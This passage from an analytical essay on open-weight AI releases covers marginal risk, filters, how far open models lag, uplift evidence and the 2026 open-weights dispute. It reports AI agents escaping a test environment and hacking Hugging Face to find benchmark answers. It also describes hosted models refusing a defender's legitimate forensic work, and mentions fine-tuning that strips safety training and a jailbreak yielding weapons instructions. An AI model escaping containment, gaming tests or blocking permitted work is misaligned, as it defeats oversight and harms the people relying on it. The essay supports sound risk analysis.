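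The accusations widened in September, when American agencies named six Chinese companies and alleged industrial-scale extraction, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that such claims had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies.

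In a later, more specific report, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly passing some of its own users' questions to Claude and presenting the replies as Kimi's, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which cites Bloomberg. In one instance Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such questions, most of them sent to its Opus models. Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 fake accounts, mostly linked to Singapore and Japan, because Anthropic doesn't allow access from China. Anthropic concluded that Moonshot used the replies to train Kimi, and said DeepSeek and Xiaomi had done similar things.

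These figures still come from the accuser, but Anthropic can see its own traffic and could plausibly detect fake accounts and forwarded questions. It can only infer what happened to the replies afterwards, because it can't see Moonshot's training runs. The report also mostly concerns Opus, whereas Kratsios's charge was about Fable. The report makes it more believable that Moonshot collected Claude's answers in bulk, but provides much less evidence about how much of K3's ability came from them.

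How much the distillation undermined Anthropic's filter depends on how much Claude contributed to Moonshot's model. If the contribution was small, Moonshot would have built a model nearly as strong without Claude, and catching the fake accounts sooner would have changed little. A large contribution would mean that a filtered service helped train an unfiltered model whose weights are now public, and Anthropic can't undo that release by closing accounts.

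## Marginal risk, and what a filter is worth when open models catch up

When a company publishes a model like Kimi K3, people who want to do harm already have other options. They can use a search engine, an older open-weight model or a closed model behind a filter. The danger the release adds depends on how much further the new model gets them. That difference is the release's marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk in the world with the release − risk in the world without it

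Marginal risk is the risk a release adds compared with a world without it. It depends on whether people could already do the same harm by other means, so a weaker model can add more risk than a powerful one.

### A six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) worked out how to assess the marginal risk of open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The 25 researchers, some from organisations that publish or host such models, thought people often argued from different unstated assumptions. For example, two people can agree that an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus but disagree about the danger, because only one has considered whether the same information is on Wikipedia.

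The framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition, including with AI.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

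Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to two kinds of misuse. They found considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let someone with no skill make them of a particular person. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models.

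The second finding dates from early 2024 and depends on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on stronger models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so someone would have to repeat the analysis before relying on it.

The team also checked seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models and judged six of them incomplete. It considered those six insufficient by themselves to show that open models add risk, but didn't call them wrong. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the marginal risk is low, and Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open models pose compared with closed ones.

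Kapoor and colleagues don't offer the framework as a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### The American government's version

In a July 2024 report to the president on open-weight models, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, defined marginal risk as the risks unique to powerful open-weight models, relative to those from other existing technologies. It counted closed-weight models among those technologies.

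How much a closed model adds to the baseline risk depends on how well its safeguards work. NTIA wrote that technical understanding of how safeguards compare was limited, and that the protections available to closed models "might end up providing significant additional protection". If they do, the baseline is safer than a list of existing models would suggest, so an open release adds more risk.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighed three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It advised the government not to restrict open weights. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the monitoring would include measuring how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, and the government would keep the option of acting later. Özcan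 and colleagues note that President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025.

### How a filter changes the baseline

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose would-be misusers would cause 100 units of harm a year if they all had an unfiltered frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). They would cause 5 if they could reach that model only through a service whose filter stops 95% of attempts, and 40 if they had only older open models.

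A company now publishes an open model equal to the closed one. If everyone can run it, harm rises to 100. Before the release, people could choose between the filtered service and the older open models, so the harm was at least 40. It was exactly 40 if everyone who could get past the filter could also have succeeded with an older model, which is plausible because both take some skill. (If the two groups didn't overlap at all, it was 45, and the release adds 55.)

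The table compares this baseline with two others. The figure of 10 for a world without AI is also invented.

| Baseline | Harm without the release | Harm the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and books only | 10 | 90 |
| Older open models, and the closed model behind its filter | 40 | 60 |
| The closed model, treated as already available to everyone | 100 | 0 |

The baseline of 40 is the right one because it describes what would happen if the company held the model back. The closed model would still exist, but the filter would stop most people from using it to do harm. Anyone who claims that the release adds nothing because "the capability is already out there" is ignoring the filter. The comparison with search engines is also useful for measuring what AI has added altogether, but it attributes to the new release harm that older models would have caused anyway.

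Kapoor and colleagues allow for this kind of baseline. They say that any comparison of an open release with a hosted one must examine the hosted model's defences, and they warn against assuming that a closed release is safer just because it is closed. An estimate of marginal risk should therefore use the filter's test results. If thieves have already spread the closed model's weights, or its operator runs it without a filter, the harm without the open release really is 100, and an equally capable open model adds no harm.

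A better filter on a closed model can therefore raise the marginal risk of someone else's open release. If the filter stopped only half of all attempts, the baseline would be 50 and the open release would add 50. With no filter, the release would add nothing. Once the filter stops 60% of attempts, the older open models set the baseline, and making the filter stricter no longer reduces the total harm.

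The baseline also changes over time. If another company would have published an equal model four months later, the first release adds 60 units a year for only four months, or 20 units. Counting only those four months is legitimate when there is good evidence about the other company's plans. But several companies can use this argument at once, each publishing because it expects the others to, even though none would otherwise have gone first.

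Tse and colleagues base testing on how an open model compares with the closed frontier, with the most intensive testing for models that exceed it and standard evaluations for models that equal it. This could understate the risk of a model that equals the frontier, because its release gives everyone unfiltered access to capabilities they could previously reach only through a filter. But elsewhere they do account for the filter, arguing that a capability safe enough for a hosted model may be too dangerous to publish.

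### Ten small steps

Even with the right baseline, comparing each release only with the one before can hide a large cumulative increase in harm. Suppose ten releases in a row each add 5 units of harm, and every developer considers an increase of up to 10 acceptable. All ten releases pass, even though together they add 50 units.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a group of governments commissioned, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring any increments. In the example, a limit of 30 units above the starting level would allow six releases and stop the seventh, even though it adds no more risk than the first.

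A fixed limit is the most direct reply to the objection, but someone has to set it and apply it to everyone. The ten releases may come from ten companies in several countries, and as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the overall trend has changed what they should release. This is sensible, but it leaves each developer to decide when the total is too high.

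Another reply is that defences also improve. If each release added 5 units of harm and society offset 4 of them, ten releases would raise harm by only 10 units. The 2025 report and Tse and colleagues both give resilience this role, and Tse and colleagues would let the acceptable level of capability depend on it. They also note that open models can help defenders build protections on their own machines. But the reply works only if the defences arrive in time, and defences against some threats take much longer to build than others.

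Despite this objection, marginal risk is still the right measure for a single decision. The company considering the tenth release can't take back the other nine. If it holds its model back, harm stays at 45 above the starting level instead of reaching 50, so its decision changes harm by 5. A government setting rules for all ten companies should look at the full 50. The following year's edition of the international report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning that small increases can add up and stresses that nobody can recall published weights. If the total turns out to be too high, later releases can't be undone, which is a reason to set the limit with some room to spare.

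The wrong baseline makes this problem worse. If closed models always reach each level of capability first, and open developers treat those models as available to everyone, every open release seems to add no risk. The total assessed risk then stays at zero however many models are released, while the actual harm keeps rising.

### What the filter still prevents

Once an open model matches a closed one, anyone able to run the open model can avoid the closed model's filter. The filter then matters only for people who can't use the open model unfiltered. They may lack the hardware or skill to run it, or may not know which hosts offer it without a filter.

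Suppose 30% of would-be misusers cannot run the open model. If the closed service had no filter, everyone could use one model or the other, and harm would be 100 units. With a filter that stops 95% of attempts, the 70% who can run the open model still cause 70 units, and the rest cause 1.5. The total is 71.5 units, so the filter prevents 28.5.

If u is the share of misusers who can't reach an unfiltered copy and b is the share of attempts that the filter stops, then:

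harm prevented = 100 × u × b

| Share who can't reach an unfiltered copy (u) | Harm prevented when b is 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95 |
| 30% | 28.5 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 5% | 4.75 |
| 0% | 0 |

This also corrects the earlier example, in which everyone could run the new open model. If 30% can't, the release would raise harm from 40 to 71.5, an increase of 31.5 rather than 60. The filter prevented 60 units of harm before the release and would still prevent 28.5 afterward.

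The formula overstates what the filter prevents, because some people who can't run a frontier model could use a smaller, older one on a laptop. If a third of the 30% can do enough harm that way, the filter prevents only about 20. It also leaves out the hosted service's logs, which may expose a novice who tries the closed model first.

The share u can change quickly even if no new model is released. A popular website that offered the open model without a filter would reduce u, because visitors wouldn't need their own hardware. If hosts filtered the open model too, u would rise, and the closed developer's filter would prevent more harm even if it stayed the same. A developer that wants its filter to keep its value therefore has an interest in whether other companies' hosts filter open models.

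Kapoor and colleagues note that many prominent image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so almost anyone can use an unfiltered copy. A filter on a closed image generator stops that company's model from making sexual images of real people, but it probably prevents little of the total harm. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that preventing the spread of the models themselves is generally not feasible. They think it more practical to act against models tailored to make these images and against the sites that distribute the images. The largest language models are still far from running on personal devices because they need whole servers.

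### How far behind open models are

A filter is worth most before an equally capable open model appears. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

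For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag was the time between that date and the day in question. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leading model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

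This test is lenient, since an open model can pass it while probably being somewhat worse. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The uncertainty range for K2.6 ran from about 148 to 159, so it had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro by the lenient test but not by the stricter one.

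Epoch gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance, possibly because open-model developers put more effort into improving scores on public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their most capable models, and models that outsiders can't test aren't scored.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports the first reason. It compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the nine public ones but by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The exact numbers are uncertain because there are only about 110 results, but a difference this large would matter to anyone planning around the lag.

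In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking alone, and put the lag at four to seven months. It tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways.

One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. They ranged in difficulty from tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience to the eight hardest, which suited experts with ten years or more. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

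The other was a set of simulated networks that a model had to break into without help. The main one involves 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it came out. The upper figure of seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro.

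| What the lag compares | Period or models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Index of many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Index of many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Hacking tests | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The general lag seems to have grown slightly, while the lag in hacking seems to have shrunk. Both could be true, since open models could be catching up in hacking while falling behind in other skills. But the growth in the general lag, from three months to four, is small next to the two-month gap between Epoch's lenient and strict tests, and AISI's comparison rests on only a few models.

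AISI notes that its simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so a model that succeeded there might not succeed against a well-protected company. It also says it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. It warns that the results apply only to hacking, and neither estimate measures how far open models lag on biological weapons.

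In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever measured. AISI says its results can't predict whether open models will repeat those advances, since they describe how fast open models caught up with earlier ones. If the earlier lag of four to seven months held again, open models would match these two between August and November.

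According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, the British institute and its American counterpart later tested how far Kimi K3 could get towards turning each of 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with any of this work. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was a long way behind the leading American models and couldn't manage the hardest stages. Open models may therefore lag longer on the most dangerous skills than on the average task, at least for a time after closed models make a large advance.

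Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. AISI estimates that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help when a model succeeds only occasionally, but they don't make up for a skill it lacks.

### What a few months are worth

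In the worked example, the filter prevents 60 units of harm a year until an equal open model arrives and 28.5 a year afterwards. With a lag of four months, it prevents 20 units before the open model arrives and 19 during the rest of the year, 39 in total. With a lag of seven months, the total is about 47. If no equal open model came that year, the total would be 60.

In this arithmetic, a delay reduces harm only while it lasts, and the danger then arrives in full. A delay is worth more if people use it to reduce the danger. Suppose a closed model shows a new capability, defenders need a time D from then to prepare for it, and an unfiltered open model catches up after a time L. If D is shorter than L, the defences are ready in time; otherwise, people are exposed for D − L.

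Cyber defence is the better case, because programmers can repair software. Defenders can use the closed model to find flaws before an open model lets everyone look for them, and attackers can't use a repaired flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. AISI calls the lag a preparation time for this reason, and describes it as short. But defenders need access to the closed model during that time, and a filter can obstruct their work unless the developer makes exceptions for them.

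People also need time to confirm and fix flaws after finding them. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes a talk by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, whose team was reviewing more than 500 potentially exploitable crashes in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). A person has to check that each one is real, because language models still sometimes invent problems. The kernel's security team must then judge its urgency, write a fix and get it through review. To deal with 500, the maintainers would have to finish about four a day over four months, or more than two a day over seven months.

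After that, everyone who uses the software has to install the repair. A phone may install it overnight, while a hospital or factory may keep old machines running for years. A lag of several months therefore probably protects organisations that update promptly much better than those that don't. The filter still provides a large benefit, which lasts after the open model arrives.

Biology is much less favourable to defenders. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He argued that defending against such viruses would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. A vaccine takes much longer to deliver than a software update because scientists have to develop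 and test it, and then it has to be manufactured and people persuaded to take it.

If the defences take two years, a lag of four months reduces the period of exposure from 24 months to 20, and a lag of seven months reduces it to 17. The filter still prevents harm in the meantime, and postponing a possible pandemic by even a few months is worth a lot. But the delay alone doesn't give defenders enough time to finish. For that, governments would have to begin before any model showed the capability, or developers would have to make the lag much longer, for example by leaving dangerous biology out of their open models.

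Amodei runs a company that sells closed models, and he was replying to a public letter in support of open ones. He presents the imbalance in biology as a worry, not a finding, and wants pre-release testing to settle such questions. He also says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open models. His point about time is hard to dispute, though, because it depends on how long vaccines take to make and distribute, not on how capable any model is.

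A steady lag can still help in biology if it applies to every new model, because misusers would always be working with the capabilities of four or seven months earlier. The faster models improve, the larger that difference in capability is. The lag doesn't stop the danger from growing, and it disappears if frontier progress slows and open models catch up.

### Clauses about rivals' releases

Some developers' safety frameworks have let them weaken their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed this only if OpenAI rigorously confirmed such a release, judged that weakening its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announced the change publicly, and kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

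Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar provision in a footnote. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then add little to the risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government for regulation.

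Both clauses rely on marginal risk. That reasoning is sound if the rival's model is available to everyone, because a safeguard that prevents nothing has drawbacks and no benefit. In the worked example, though, the filter still prevents 28.5 units after an equal open model appears, so OpenAI's condition about overall risk would forbid removing it, and Anthropic would be wrong to call its contribution small. A company that uses such a clause should therefore estimate how many people can actually get an unfiltered copy of the rival's model, not just show that the model exists.

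The filter's remaining value also depends on how the rival releases its model. If the rival offers a hosted service without a filter, almost anyone with a browser can use it, and the first company's filter loses nearly all its value at once. But the rival can add a filter later, so the first company should be ready to restore its own. If the rival publishes its weights, fewer people can use the model at first, but the release is permanent and the number of users will grow as hardware gets cheaper.

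Such clauses are riskiest when the open developer also misjudges the baseline. It publishes its model because the closed model already exists, ignoring the closed model's filter, and reports that it has added no harm. Harm rises from 40 to 71.5. The closed developer then removes its filter because an open model exists, assuming that everyone can run it, and also reports that it has added no harm. Harm rises to 100. Together, the two companies have added 60 units of harm that neither counted.

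## What follows for decisions to release weights

A company that has trained a highly capable model has to decide whether to publish its weights. The case against publishing turns the dependence on hosting into an argument with five premises:

1. The model gives serious uplift, meaning that access to it greatly increases some people's ability to cause harm.
2. Filters and monitoring are what keep the hosted version acceptably safe.
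3. Neither survives the release of the weights.
4. Safeguards in the weights don't make up for the loss.
5. Nobody can undo a release.

Therefore the company should not release the weights.

The conclusion also requires weighing the risk of an open release against its benefits. Some of these benefits, such as research on the model's internals and offline use, aren't available from a hosted service. Tse and colleagues start from the position that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. Someone could accept all five premises and still favour release, though most defenders of open weights dispute at least one premise. The argument also covers only models that satisfy premise 1, and most open-weight models probably don't.

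### Evidence of uplift

Premise 1 is about what people manage to do, so benchmark scores can't establish it. A model may answer virology questions better than an expert, yet a beginner who follows its advice may still ruin the experiment.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised controlled trial. In a laboratory, 153 novices attempted practical biology tasks, some with the help of language models from mid-2025 and some without. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome. The few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten or fewer participants. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan before they learned which participants had used the models, so they could not pick a favourable measure afterwards. For biology, this is the best public evidence against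 premise 1.

The trial tested 153 novices, a sample small enough to miss a moderate effect. Someone with a biology degree might gain more from the same advice because they can carry it out. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and as far as is publicly known, nobody has repeated the trial with models from 2026. The result is a good reason to doubt that a high benchmark score means a model can make a novice dangerous, but it gives little reason to assume that a model released a year later is safe.

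The evidence for hacking is stronger, partly because a model can carry out the work itself. In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing each step. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a month later and published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The count is the company's own, and finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Still, premise 1 could be true of a model's hacking skills but unproven for its biology skills, so a developer has to assess each kind of harm separately.

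### Filters that block defenders

Misuse detected on a hosted service gives Premise 2 some support. In 2026, Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could do this partly because it runs the model itself.

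The same controls can hinder people defending themselves, and the Hugging Face break-in is the clearest example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that began with a malicious dataset that ran code on the machine processing it. The agents then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. To find out what they had done, the company wanted language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

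The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first blocked its requests because their guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own machines, finished in hours work that would usually have taken days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

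Hugging Face adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. This is consistent with premise 2, since a filter can be necessary against attackers and still hinder everyone else. Exemptions for vetted customers would reduce this problem, but a company would have to apply in advance because it can't wait for a manual check while someone is inside its network.

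The case is a good reason to let defenders have models like GLM-5.2. It is a much weaker reason to publish a stronger model, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job despite being several months behind the best closed models at hacking. A defender facing a faster or subtler attack might need a stronger model.

The Hugging Face attack also counts against treating closed weights as sufficient protection. The attackers were OpenAI's own models, including one that the company described as an internal prototype. They had escaped from a test environment and were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a hacking benchmark. According to Forlini, who cites Reuters, OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. No weights had leaked, but OpenAI wasn't monitoring the models closely enough. Premise 2 therefore holds only for a developer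 whose filters and monitoring work in practice, including during its own tests.

### What a release leaves in place

For filters, premise 3 follows from the argument about who chooses the serving software. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that this premise makes hosted models look safer than they are. Many companies let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. Researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Gomes argues that restricting weights closes only one route to this attack.

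A customer who retrains a hosted model can remove its learned refusals, but still has to use it through the operator's software, where a separate classifier can check the answers. The operator can also detect the attempt and cut off the customer, neither of which is possible once the customer has the weights (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*).

A developer could keep some control by publishing only part of the model. In what Casper and colleagues call split deployment, the user runs some of the layers and the developer keeps the rest on a server. The user can't produce a reply alone, so the developer could in principle refuse to continue a dangerous one. But the two machines have to exchange data for every token, which is slow, and attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small. Nobody yet knows how much of a large model a developer would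 have to hold back to prevent this. Split deployment might give researchers some of what they want from an open-weight release, but Casper and colleagues don't count it as one, so premise 3 still holds.

Premise 4 is the one most likely to become false. Refusal training can be removed in minutes, but strictly filtered training data has withstood long attacks in small models. A developer that showed the same for the specific large model it wanted to release could answer the argument, at least for biology. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of models that work with genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and whose developers had left out dangerous data. The researchers found that fine-tuning might still restore the harmful capabilities. They didn't need to retrain one of the models, Evo 2, because a simple probe of its internal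 activations predicted virulence about as well as a model trained without the filtering.

### Waiting and publishing later

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because users keep the copies they download. Casper and colleagues report that the model had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

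A company that is unsure whether to release a model's weights can keep both options open by waiting, but waiting can also have lasting effects. According to an article in Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models because they can't afford to train their own; if the United States shut down its open-weight development, they would build on Chinese models instead and might not switch back. Gomes adds that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards unofficial tools and foreign providers, where nobody can audit what they do.

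These are good objections to a national ban. They are weaker against one company holding back one dangerous model, because start-ups and universities would still have all the less dangerous ones. They matter more if a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model. In that case, the company needs evidence about the rival's plans and should count only the harm its own release brings forward.

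### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies, investors and other organisations responded with a public letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, which left Anthropic as the only leading developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. CBS News later counted more than 70 companies that had signed.

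The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can adapt a model, keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Competition also spreads the gains. The signatories accept that developers lose control of the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to threats.

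The signatories also think openness may be one of the most important routes to safety. Closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

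Anthropic published Amodei's reply on 27 July. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American companies from using them would protect those companies' AI suppliers from competition but do little about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worried more that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful models, whether or not it published them.

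Amodei proposed three measures instead: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He said the testing would work only if it were global and included China, which he thought might agree because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

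He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and customer control. But he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely", and gave the example of biology, where defences take years to build.

Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Despite their public quarrel, neither wants a ban, and both want targeted measures against unlawful copying of closed models. They mainly differ over when protection should start. The operator of a hosted model can wait for evidence of harm and then respond, but if the weights are published, others will already have copies by the time harm is demonstrated. That favours Amodei's demand for tests before release, at least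 for the most capable models.

The comparison with open-source software also works less well for misuse than the signatories suggest. People who run a web server want to fix its flaws, but someone who wants help with a weapon wouldn't want to install a better safeguard. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week breaking the safeguards of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told the developer, Moonshot AI, but had heard nothing back, according to CBS News. Even if Moonshot had repaired the model at once, anyone could have kept using the old version.

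Neither side has offered much evidence about defenders. The Hugging Face case supports the signatories on cybersecurity, while Amodei's example is a worry about a different field. The middle position in a Tech Policy Press article seems right: banning open models is a terrible idea, but that doesn't mean their developers should be exempt from duties to reduce risk.

### Testing a model that will have no filter

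A developer usually tests the product it plans to sell, with its refusals and filters in place. The most dangerous users of an open release will remove those protections, so the developer has to test the most harmful version that someone else could make from the weights.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tested what an attacker could do with its weights. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then tried to fine-tune the model as this attacker would, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful answers. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

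For both biology and hacking, the researchers made a version of gpt-oss that complied with unsafe requests. They then trained the biology version to search the web and answer questions from specialist datasets. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another model, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. They trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

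The biology results show why tests should use the altered model. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat OpenAI's human expert baseline of 20%. It scored below the experts' baseline of 54% at finding errors in protocols. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, a closed model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on average in four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.

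Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. The gains on professional-level challenges were within the margin of error, and no model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, which training on hacking exercises didn't fix.

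OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, and other open models already came close to the altered model on most of the biology tests, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little risk. Comparing gpt-oss with o3 is a reasonable check against OpenAI's threshold but a poor measure of marginal risk, because the team used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public could at best approximate with jailbreaks. The comparison with other open models is more relevant. It was also cautious in one respect, since the team didn't fine-tune the other models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

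The test may still have underestimated what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model simple tools, and they didn't try adding back the weapons-related documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI said it had adopted nine, and METR thought it had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations. METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High biological capability, but it didn't disclose them or the reasons for them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to reaching them.

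The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also didn't consider an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a legitimate biology company that retrained the model extensively and published the result. The company worries me more than the attacker, since it would have good data and no reason to hide its work.

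In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's decision as well as its test. They object that OpenAI compared its model with whatever else was available, a baseline that shifts as new models come out, and that it applied its own framework without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. The criticism about oversight is a little harsh given METR's review, but METR advised on the method and had no say in the decision. OpenAI's test was also much better than usual practice. In early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

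A better test would go beyond fine-tuning. People also merge models, delete parts of them, compress them or connect them to search engines, and a safeguard that withstands one change can fail against another. Outside reviewers would need the full weights to try these changes, and the developer would need to publish its passing threshold before seeing the results. The test would still cover only methods known at the time. Fine-tuning techniques will improve while the published weights stay available, so a model that barely passes at release could fail a year later. The developer should therefore require a comfortable margin.

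### Who the remaining levers can reach

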